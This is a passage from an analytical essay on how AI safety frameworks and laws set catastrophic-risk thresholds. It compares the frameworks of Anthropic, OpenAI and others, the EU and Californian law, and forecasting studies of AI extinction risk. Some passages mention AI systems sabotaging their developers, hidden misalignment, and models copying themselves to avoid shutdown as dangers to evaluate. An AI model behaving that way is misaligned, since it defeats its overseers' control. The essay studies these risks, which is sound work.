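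The condition of caring little about forgone gains is the hardest to satisfy. Sunstein thinks that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. There may also be a great many uncertain catastrophes. A society that spent heavily to eliminate each of a thousand of them could have nothing left for hazards that were merely very bad but had a 90 percent chance of happening.

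Sunstein doesn't reject maximin, though. Some economists object that it assumes infinite risk aversion. Others follow Savage in saying that genuine uncertainty doesn't exist. Sunstein replies that an observer could infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices, just as from people's, and that the dogs can still face real uncertainty. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, their potential gains are similar, and the precaution doesn't cost too much. In the hardest cases, he thinks no simple rule works, but that strong measures against a possible catastrophe are reasonable when waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

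Sunstein's conditions support some thresholds more than others. If Heron's developer blocks dangerous questions about biology, most users lose nothing and the company keeps nearly all its sales, so the gains are similar with or without the filter. The worst case is far worse without it. If the threshold required the developer to stop training, everyone would lose any benefits the next model might have brought, and the conditions would support that threshold much less.

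### Inaction has a worst case too

Druzin and colleagues quote Sunstein's complaint in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle threatens to paralyse people by "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". A withheld model might have helped develop a vaccine against the next pandemic. Nobody can prove that withholding it is safe, so a strict demand for proof of safety would forbid both the release and the delay. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein described possible "miracles" from new technology as a mirror image of worst cases.

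This objection is strong against a universal rule that nobody may do anything until they prove it harmless, but weaker against a threshold that names one danger and one safeguard. The Rio Declaration covers only "cost-effective" measures, which already excludes a precaution that does more harm than the danger it addresses. A developer can also reduce the conflict by designing the safeguard well, for example by giving vetted vaccine researchers access to a version of Heron without the biology filter.

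Neither reply is enough when the only available precaution is a long delay. Delaying and going ahead might then both lead to disaster, and shifting the burden of proof doesn't help us decide which disaster to fear more.

### A trigger still needs a measurement

Someone still has to test Heron to find out whether it crosses the threshold. A defender can answer that this test has to establish much less than a risk assessment does. The developer needs to show only that the uplift is below some level, and doesn't have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack. Koessler and colleagues, who prefer risk thresholds in principle, agree that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk.

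But no trial can show that the uplift is exactly zero. The earlier figure of 165 volunteers depended on treating any uplift below 20 percentage points as tolerable. Ruling out an uplift of five points would take about sixteen times as many volunteers, or more than 2,600. The developer also has to choose a level of confidence, and 99 percent would require more volunteers than 95 percent.

The precautionary reply therefore answers the charge of false precision better than the charge of ambiguity. If a test is merely noisy, developers can follow the precautionary rule, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied safeguards on this basis. But when people disagree about how much uplift is tolerable, or how much certainty is enough, somebody has to settle those questions before the burden of proof can be applied. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* argues for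 "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, and for setting them through deliberation among several groups of stakeholders. That would make the choice more legitimate, though the participants might still disagree.

### Dangers without a threshold

Most frameworks require a developer to prove only that its model lacks the capabilities on the developer's list. The developer doesn't have to rule out harm that the model could cause in ways nobody has listed.

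Druzin and colleagues would guard against such dangers by keeping AI products off the market until people fully understand their potential adverse effects. This standard would be nearly impossible to meet for a general-purpose model, because the developer would have to rule out unknown dangers. A developer can meet a burden of proof only if it specifies which dangers to rule out.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* offers a compromise. It is part of a voluntary code that helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess a set of specified dangers and look for others, using incidents, near misses and what they learn after release. They must also run open-ended tests meant to reveal unexpected behaviour. This should leave fewer dangers unknown, but developers still only have to show that a danger is acceptable once somebody has noticed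 it.

The chapter also invokes the precautionary principle by name, for cases where the scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment. On that basis, signatories should take current trends in adoption and research into account when they identify risks, which is quite a mild consequence. The required safety margin is more demanding. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must allow for the possibility that their tests understated the model's abilities, that the model will improve, or that users will bypass the safeguards.

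### Who pays for the precaution

A precaution offers little protection if the developer can drop it as soon as it becomes expensive. Google DeepMind's 2024 announcement left room for this, because the company would respond to an early warning by considering "the overall balance of benefits and risks". Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, warned that political actors may unjustifiably delay a precaution when they would have to pay for it now and its benefits would come in the distant future. A company with a rival about to launch has at least as much reason to delay precautions.

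A defender can reply that cost should count. If safeguards against a $100 billion catastrophe cost $10 billion, their expected benefit exceeds their cost only if they reduce the catastrophe's probability by more than 10 percentage points. If the highest credible estimate of that probability is 5 percent, they can't meet that condition. A developer that dropped them could be following the same reasoning that led it to adopt cheaper safeguards.

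That reply works only if the developer counts everyone's losses. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the world $100 billion, but the company is worth $1 billion and can lose no more than that. Safeguards costing $100 million are worthwhile for the public if they avert a chance of catastrophe above 0.1 percent, but for shareholders only if that chance is above 10 percent. If it is between 0.1 and 10 percent, an executive who honestly weighs costs against benefits for the shareholders will skip a precaution that the public should want.

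A developer could make its precaution more credible by publishing, before it has a model to sell, how large the losses from a safeguard would have to be for it to abandon that safeguard, and whose losses it would count. Alternatively, a regulator could make the decision. The European Commission's chapter partly limits developers' discretion. Signatories may proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable, and otherwise must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary. They must justify that determination in a report to the EU's AI Office, but they write the criteria for acceptable risk themselves.

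## What the frameworks and laws put numbers on

If developers and lawmakers treat catastrophic risk as calculable, their rules should contain a calculation, or at least a number derived from one. The rules do contain numbers, which can refer to the computation used in training, a model's test performance, the speed of research, the size of a harm or its probability. To set a limit on risk, a rule must specify both the size of a harm and its probability.

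### Anthropic's thresholds for weapons and sabotage

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* effective from 8 July 2026 lists four capability thresholds. The first contains no number. A model crosses this threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

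The second threshold concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few specialists who could otherwise design such a weapon. The footnotes give rough quantities: the team might have millions of dollars, there might be hundreds of such specialists in the world, and the weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic doesn't estimate how likely such a team is to exist or succeed.

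The third threshold comes closest to stating a probability. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, if they could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to "substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic doesn't specify the present odds or how large a rise would be substantial. A rise from 1 to 2 percent could be considered substantial because it doubles the odds, or small because it adds only one percentage point.

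The policy also describes catastrophic risk in words, as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Kasirzadeh criticised the 2023 version for choosing "thousands of deaths" without explaining why. Anthropic has avoided that objection by leaving the size of a catastrophe vague, but the vaguer definition is no better justified.

### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's fourth threshold, for AI systems that automate research, involves the most arithmetic. A company can reach it in two ways, one of which is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic defines competitive as within a factor of five, so if those employees cost a billion dollars a year, models that did the same work for five billion would meet the threshold.

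The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. In February 2026, Anthropic described this as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers could take that to mean that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive, which doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. So in April Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities improving twice as fast.

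A footnote in the policy gives an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computation as the year before, and that better algorithms make each unit of computation three times as effective. The combined improvement is ninefold. Twice the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one:

$$(3 \times 3)^2 = 81$$

The threshold is therefore an 81-fold improvement in a year. Doubling nine would give 18, which is far too low.

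Anthropic revised the threshold again in July to exclude cases in which AI tools merely keep progress from slowing down. Suppose the ninefold rate would have fallen to threefold without AI tools, but the tools kept it at ninefold. Progress would then be twice as fast as without them, since two threefold years make one ninefold year. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as crossed, because progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate the company saw before AI contributed significantly, measured over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

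Applying this threshold requires a good deal of judgement. Nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI, so someone has to estimate it. Anthropic may also count a doubling it expects but hasn't yet observed. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in November the company declared the threshold met on that basis. Anthropic writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

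Anthropic's factor of two measures the speed of research. Anthropic doesn't derive it from a probability of catastrophe, so it would be the same whether a doubling carried a 0.01 percent or a 10 percent chance of one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also sets its highest threshold for AI self-improvement partly by speed, but uses a factor of five. A model crosses it if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. The two factors aren't directly comparable because the companies measure slightly different things, but neither company explains its factor by how much danger it would allow.

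### OpenAI's two sizes of catastrophe

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new Preparedness Framework was on the way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, described new safety cases and a safety review before each stage of a model's use. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a replacement for the April 2025 framework by December.

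OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of Californian law and the European code of practice. When it published this document in May 2026, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

The two documents define the harm differently. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The newer document covers risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars of property damage or losses, in a single incident. Its thresholds are dozens of times lower for deaths and hundreds of times lower for money. OpenAI acknowledges that the definitions may differ.

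Yet the corresponding capability thresholds are worded almost identically. In both documents, a model crosses a biology threshold if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives beginners "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. If OpenAI had calculated this threshold from an acceptable amount of harm, a much smaller amount would probably have produced a stricter threshold. If the lower figures only determine which risks the document covers, as OpenAI could reply, then the company chose its thresholds by judging capabilities rather than by working back from an amount of harm.

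OpenAI nevertheless claims to do something close to a calculation, writing that it currently estimates "the severity and probability of harm" from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It says it estimates risks, where practicable, using tiers that describe what a model can do or help someone do. It also says the tiers for weapons quantify capabilities, but their published definitions contain no performance figures. Test scores do play a part, because OpenAI compares them with performance levels chosen in advance.

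Heron's developer could use the same method to put Heron in the second biology tier, meaning that a beginner can make a known pathogen with its help. The developer would still know nothing about how many beginners want to make one. Calling this placement an estimate of probability is misleading, unless OpenAI has made further estimates that it hasn't published.

The acceptable level of risk is also stated in words rather than numbers. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what that phrase means. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

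Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework used wording closer to that of a risk threshold. It defined thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks by whether a model's help would lead to additional expected harm "at severe scale", but gave no figure for the probability or the severity. Meta's 2025 framework started from catastrophic outcomes, also described in words.

### What the laws count

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities that bring extra duties if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. A second presumption, about reach, applies when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Officials can check both numbers fairly easily.

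The Act also defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but it sets no limit on how probable or severe a harm from a general-purpose model may be. The European code of practice goes further by requiring signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, though they can do so in words, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for severity. They must also define measurable risk tiers in terms of a model's capabilities, and may add risk estimates. OpenAI's description of its cyber tiers closely follows the code's wording, so its claim to estimate probabilities may come more from the code than from any new method.

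California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European figure. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would therefore fall under the European presumption but not the Californian law. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 also quantifies harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The law requires large developers to publish a framework and explain how they define their capability thresholds, but it doesn't set the thresholds. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to a million dollars per violation, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety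 Frameworks* warns that what would count as a violation is legally unclear.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now follows California's definitions closely. The version that the legislature passed in 2025, before lawmakers amended it, set the threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, and banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm.

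A limit on the size of harm doesn't specify how probable the harm must be. Suppose one model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to an attack that kills 100,000 people, and another has an even chance of contributing to an accident that kills 60. The expected deaths are 100 and 30. Both harms exceed California's limit, but a court would have to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is a "material" risk. If the court decided it isn't, the law would cover the second model but not the first, even though the first model's expected death toll is higher.

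Anthropic has proposed a similar limit for federal law. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Dagens PS's *Kravet från Anthropic* traces these limits to SB 53. The draft replaces SB 53's "material" with "imminent", which sounds stricter but still doesn't put a number on the likelihood.

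The main numbers and their substitutes are these:

| Document | Computation | Test performance | Speed of research | Size of harm | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | None | None | Twice the earlier rate | Comparable to COVID-19, for novel weapons | "Substantially higher odds"; no figure |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | None | None | Five times the 2024 rate | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No figure |
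| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Uses the legal figures | Levels chosen in advance; no figures in the tiers | None | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion | Claims an estimate; no figure |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | None | None | "Substantially" faster; no figure | "Severe"; no figure | "Expected harm"; no figure |
| Meta's framework, 2025 | None | None | None | "Catastrophic"; no figure | No figure |
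| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | None | None | No figure | Part of the definition of risk; no figure |
| EU code of practice | Uses the Act's figure | Developer chooses | None | Developer estimates | Developer estimates, in words if it prefers |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | None | None | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material"; no figure |
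| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | None | None | As in California | As in California |

### Marked down for the missing number

SaferAI treats the empty last column as a fault. In December 2025, its researchers scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The researchers gave each company a score on every criterion, with supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

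In their ideal framework, a company first states the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then chooses measurable signs of risk, such as a test score, and of how well its safeguards work. If the risk measure reaches a certain level, the safeguard measure must reach a matching level, and the company uses a risk model to show that the remaining risk is below its stated maximum. The researchers think an explicit maximum also lets outsiders notice when a company lowers its standards.

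No company came close to this ideal. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining the risk they would tolerate. The researchers complained that companies often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions, "quantitative or qualitative". A company could therefore presumably have earned some credit without giving a probability, by describing exactly what it meant by "severe".

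SaferAI gives companies lower scores for leaving out numbers that critics of calculation distrust. If a developer announced that it would accept a 0.01 percent annual chance of causing a thousand deaths, its score would probably rise, but Narayanan and Kapoor could cite that figure as a "pseudo-precise" number. The low scores are therefore good evidence against the accusation that companies already govern by calculated probabilities.

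The reason the numbers are missing is less clear. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 75 percent for governance but only 39 percent for analysing and evaluating risk. They suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas the methods for analysing frontier AI risk may still be in development. Howell would expect the same result because she doubts that anyone can have the necessary knowledge. The scores fit both explanations, and they would also fit a third, that companies prefer not to commit themselves.

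The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement, that a written commitment may not match what a company does, and that the scores depend more on whether a commitment exists than on its quality. The study also predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's newer document, so some scores could have changed.

### Probabilities in words

The thresholds in these documents contain no probability of catastrophe that a reader could check. Taken literally, the accusation that developers and lawmakers calculate such a probability and base their thresholds on it is false here.

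There is more support for the milder criticism that these documents present what are mostly judgements as if they were calculations. Anthropic said when it introduced its rewritten policy in February 2026 that its new Risk Reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But the main claims about misaligned AI in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August are in words. For example, it describes expected harm from known misalignment as "low", and severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about as "very unlikely".

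Anthropic supports the second claim with four others. It says its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely". Its experience with deliberately harmful training and the way it trained the current models each make it "somewhat unlikely". One reader might take "somewhat unlikely" to mean 40 percent and another 15, so they could reach very different overall probabilities even if both accept all four claims. They would also need to know how much the four pieces of evidence overlap. If the same blind spot could distort both the assessment of earlier models and that of the current ones, the two together provide little more support than one.

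These are judgements about probability, and Anthropic uses such judgements to explain why it thinks it can keep developing and deploying its models. Its policy requires it to assess the risk that remains after safeguards, for each threat and overall, and to explain why the benefits justify that risk. In the previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised to "keep risks below acceptable levels". A company can't keep that promise without some belief about how likely harm is, even if it publishes no number.

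### Listed dangers and decisive tests

The other version of the charge is that, even though nobody calculates anything, the documents assume a list of known dangers and a test that can settle whether a model has reached a threshold. The charge is largely right about the list. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes this assumption explicit, because the company tracks a capability only if it can identify a causal pathway to severe harm and build tests that closely follow the danger.

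The need for a test can also narrow the range of risks a company evaluates. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because this is "more tractable to assess". Its better reason is that faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers. OpenAI includes harmful manipulation among its risks but has no developed tiers for it, and relies mainly on monitoring after release. This approach at least lets a framework include a risk that nobody knows how to measure.

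SaferAI found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, but the European code requires signatories to look beyond the dangers it specifies. In its August report, Anthropic argues that its account of the threats from misalignment is sufficient. That amounts to claiming the list is complete, which is much harder to support than a claim about any one threat on it.

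The claim that these policies rely on decisive tests was fairer in 2023 than it is now. Anthropic's first policy called for tests specified in advance and a sixfold buffer of effective computation below each threshold. The company dropped both in October 2024 because fixed tests could miss emerging risks and the science was not mature enough to determine the buffer's size. It had also found that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the buffer. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

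OpenAI now similarly concedes that some of its tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but that passing them doesn't prove it has. The company therefore also considers expert opinion and the quality of the tests to reach a "holistic judgment". The amount of computation is the only measurement in the table that settles anything by itself, and lawmakers use it to decide who has duties, not which models are safe.

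Anthropic now requires a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, instead of listing required controls. This suits a danger that no single test can measure, but it gives outsiders less to hold the company to. Anthropic concedes that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", which is ambiguity in the strict sense. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers' arguments are adequate. Under its own policy, however, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't stop a release.

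## Whether the estimates can be checked

Collman and his co-authors want companies to publish a probability of catastrophe so that others can criticise it. Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures are too unreliable to guide a government. Both positions depend on how well people can estimate the chance of a disaster before it happens. Engineers were making such estimates for reactors and spacecraft by the 1970s and 1980s, and those estimates are now old enough to compare with events. Organised attempts to estimate the risks of AI are much more recent, and so far only their short-run forecasts can be checked.

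### A reactor estimate made before the accidents

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. No commercial reactor of the kind it covered had ever melted down, so the team could not estimate the probability of a meltdown by counting past ones. Jackson and colleagues describe the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards through the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts from one fault, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens if each safety system works or fails.

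Suppose a certain pipe bursts once in 100 years, the main cooling system fails one in every 100 times operators need it, and the backup fails one in every 50. Multiplying these gives one meltdown by this route every 500,000 years. Engineers can calculate that figure without seeing a meltdown, because they have records for pipes and pumps. But the multiplication assumes that the two cooling systems fail independently. If they share a power supply that fails one in every 1,000 times it is needed, that fault alone would cause a meltdown every 100,000 years.

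The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis called the method a substantial advance but couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. The group thought the error bounds were "greatly understated". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979, and two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

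By then, American plants had run for roughly 400 reactor-years, so the study's figure implied only about a 2 percent chance of a meltdown. A rate ten times higher would have made the chance about 18 percent. The accident was therefore about nine times more likely under the higher rate, which is fair evidence that the estimate was too low but far from proof.

By the end of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for more than 14,000 reactor-years, and five large ones had melted down, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 3,000 reactor-years, nearly seven times the study's rate. Counting Fukushima as a single accident, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, gives about one per 5,000. The comparison is crude, since Chernobyl was a Soviet design that the study never examined. Still, it suggests that the estimate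 was wrong by less than a factor of ten, which is the accuracy Collman and his co-authors would accept. It also suggests that Lewis's group was right to distrust the error bounds.

The study did better at identifying what was dangerous. Regulators had focused on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and the operators misread the leak and cut back the emergency cooling.

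Nuclear regulators kept using probabilistic analysis. In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked every American plant to look for its own vulnerabilities to severe accidents, and by 1995 its policy was to use probabilistic analysis more widely, as a complement to its older engineering requirements. An analyst can correctly judge that one valve matters more to safety than another even if the estimate of total risk is wrong.

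### A thousandfold disagreement about one spacecraft

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any flight ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher estimates and the managers gave the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that at one in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

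Before Challenger was lost on the programme's twenty-fifth flight, the Shuttle's record could hardly have settled whether the engineers or the managers were right. If the engineers were right, the chance of completing the first 24 flights safely was about 79 percent, and if the managers were right it was almost 100 percent. Those 24 successes therefore favoured the managers by only about 1.3 to one. The loss on the next flight favoured the engineers by a factor of 1,000, so the 25 flights together favoured them by nearly 800 to one. The programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, or about one loss in every 68 flights.

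But even before the Challenger accident, the record of earlier rocket flights gave people a reason to prefer the engineers' figure. Feynman cited a safety officer's study of nearly 2,900 flights, of which 121 had failed, about one in 25. With modern parts and special care, the failure rate might fall to around one in 100. The managers replied that a vehicle carrying people necessarily had a probability of success very close to one. Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that the probability was close to one or that it ought to be.

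An estimate of a machine's failure risk can be useful before the machine has ever failed, if it rests on the failure records of its parts or of similar machines. Narayanan and Kapoor object that forecasters of AI extinction have neither kind of record.

### Four months of argument, then eight weeks more

The largest attempt to get such numbers for AI was a tournament held between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how it brought 89 experts on threats to humanity together with 80 superforecasters, whose record of accuracy covers questions up to about two years ahead. Participants could earn money for their forecasts and for persuading one another. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. In percentage points, the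 two groups disagreed most about AI, where their medians were the 3 percent and 0.38 percent already mentioned, and least about nuclear war.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, try to explain why four months of discussion changed few participants' minds. They find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less puzzling if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where they would never be embarrassed by being proved wrong. They note, in favour of the second explanation, that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

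The format may have been part of the problem. In the comments on the announcement, one participant said they had often waited more than a week for feedback, and by then the question was no longer fresh. Another doubted that written comments suited such a complicated subject.

The Institute's next study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, ran in April and May 2023 and dealt with some of these problems. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven concerned participants were all experts, referred by people in the effective altruism community and by staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Both groups had eight weeks of reading, written discussion and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

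The question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. The sceptics' arguments had little to do with that fall, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI after the release of GPT-4.

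The two groups understood each other's arguments and could summarise them well. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. The groups disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

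The two groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period and a wider range of harms. The median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being, and the median concerned participant gave a 40 percent chance. Much of the gap at 2100 therefore comes from disagreement over timing and which outcomes count.

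### Looking for evidence that would settle it

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to find cruxes, which are questions with an answer by about 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. They illustrate a fairly good one with a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the crux comes true, in which case her estimate would fall to 6.2 percent. If it doesn't come true, her estimate would rise to 29.7. These figures have to average out to her present belief:

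$$0.2 \times 6.2 + 0.8 \times 29.7 = 25$$

Learning the answer to a crux can be expected to bring two people's estimates closer together, even though neither person can predict which way her own estimate will move. If she could, she should have changed it already. One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The typical sceptic would become more worried if that happened, and the concerned group would become less worried if it didn't. But for the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

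The participants were chosen because they disagreed, so these results can't show how common such disagreement is. They do show that it can persist even after people who understand each other's reasons work hard to resolve it. The participants also expected most of it to remain after several more years of evidence.

### The forecasts that have come due

By the autumn of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across that question and three tests of language models, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability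 of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent.

The rest of the record doesn't support trusting the experts more about extinction. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts did worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

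Forecasters' short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risks. Knowing who the better forecasters are would therefore give a government little help in choosing between 0.38 and 3 percent. This could change in 2030, when more of the questions can be scored.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In a 2026 post, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Institute judged from recent test results that its median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating AI progress, the same direction of error as in 2022. In the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers answers from April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier. Assuming that artificial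 general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median expert now dates it to 2050 and the median superforecaster to 2047. The definition is demanding, as the system must outdo a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* points out that for some questions about future scenarios, panellists predict what share of the panel will eventually choose each scenario, and the Institute reports that share as a probability. Someone who is 51 percent sure that 30 percent of the panel will choose slow progress, and someone who is 99 percent sure of it, both answer 30. The critic is right that neither has stated a 30 percent probability of slow progress. The objection doesn't apply to forecasts of a date or a test score, which the Institute can compare with what happens.

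### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

Forecasts of extinction from AI can be checked only if humanity survives, and even then the check will be weak. The sceptics in the second study gave a 99.88 percent chance that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe, and the concerned group gave 80 percent, so that outcome would favour the sceptics by about 1.25 to one. This evidence would be roughly as informative as the Shuttle's first 24 safe flights and would take three-quarters of a century to collect.

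Without a check, estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Institute surveyed 912 college graduates and got a median of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, it first gave people example probabilities of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to one in 15 million and one in 30 million, according to *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. The AI figure dropped by a factor of 600,000, and either the examples or the format could be responsible. An Institute employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among experts, who had mostly thought about the subject before, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the gap between the experts'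 and superforecasters' estimates.

The same essay considers terrorism, a danger with far more data. Researchers have records of more than 13,000 attacks, and the death tolls follow a clear mathematical curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives about a 3 in a billion chance that an attack causes extinction within 50 years. But the recorded death tolls span about a factor of 1,000, and the extension covers another factor of ten million. If the curve bent very slightly downwards, the estimate could be a thousand times lower. Even a long record of small disasters is a poor guide to the largest possible one unless someone understands why the pattern should continue.

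### Three readings of one model

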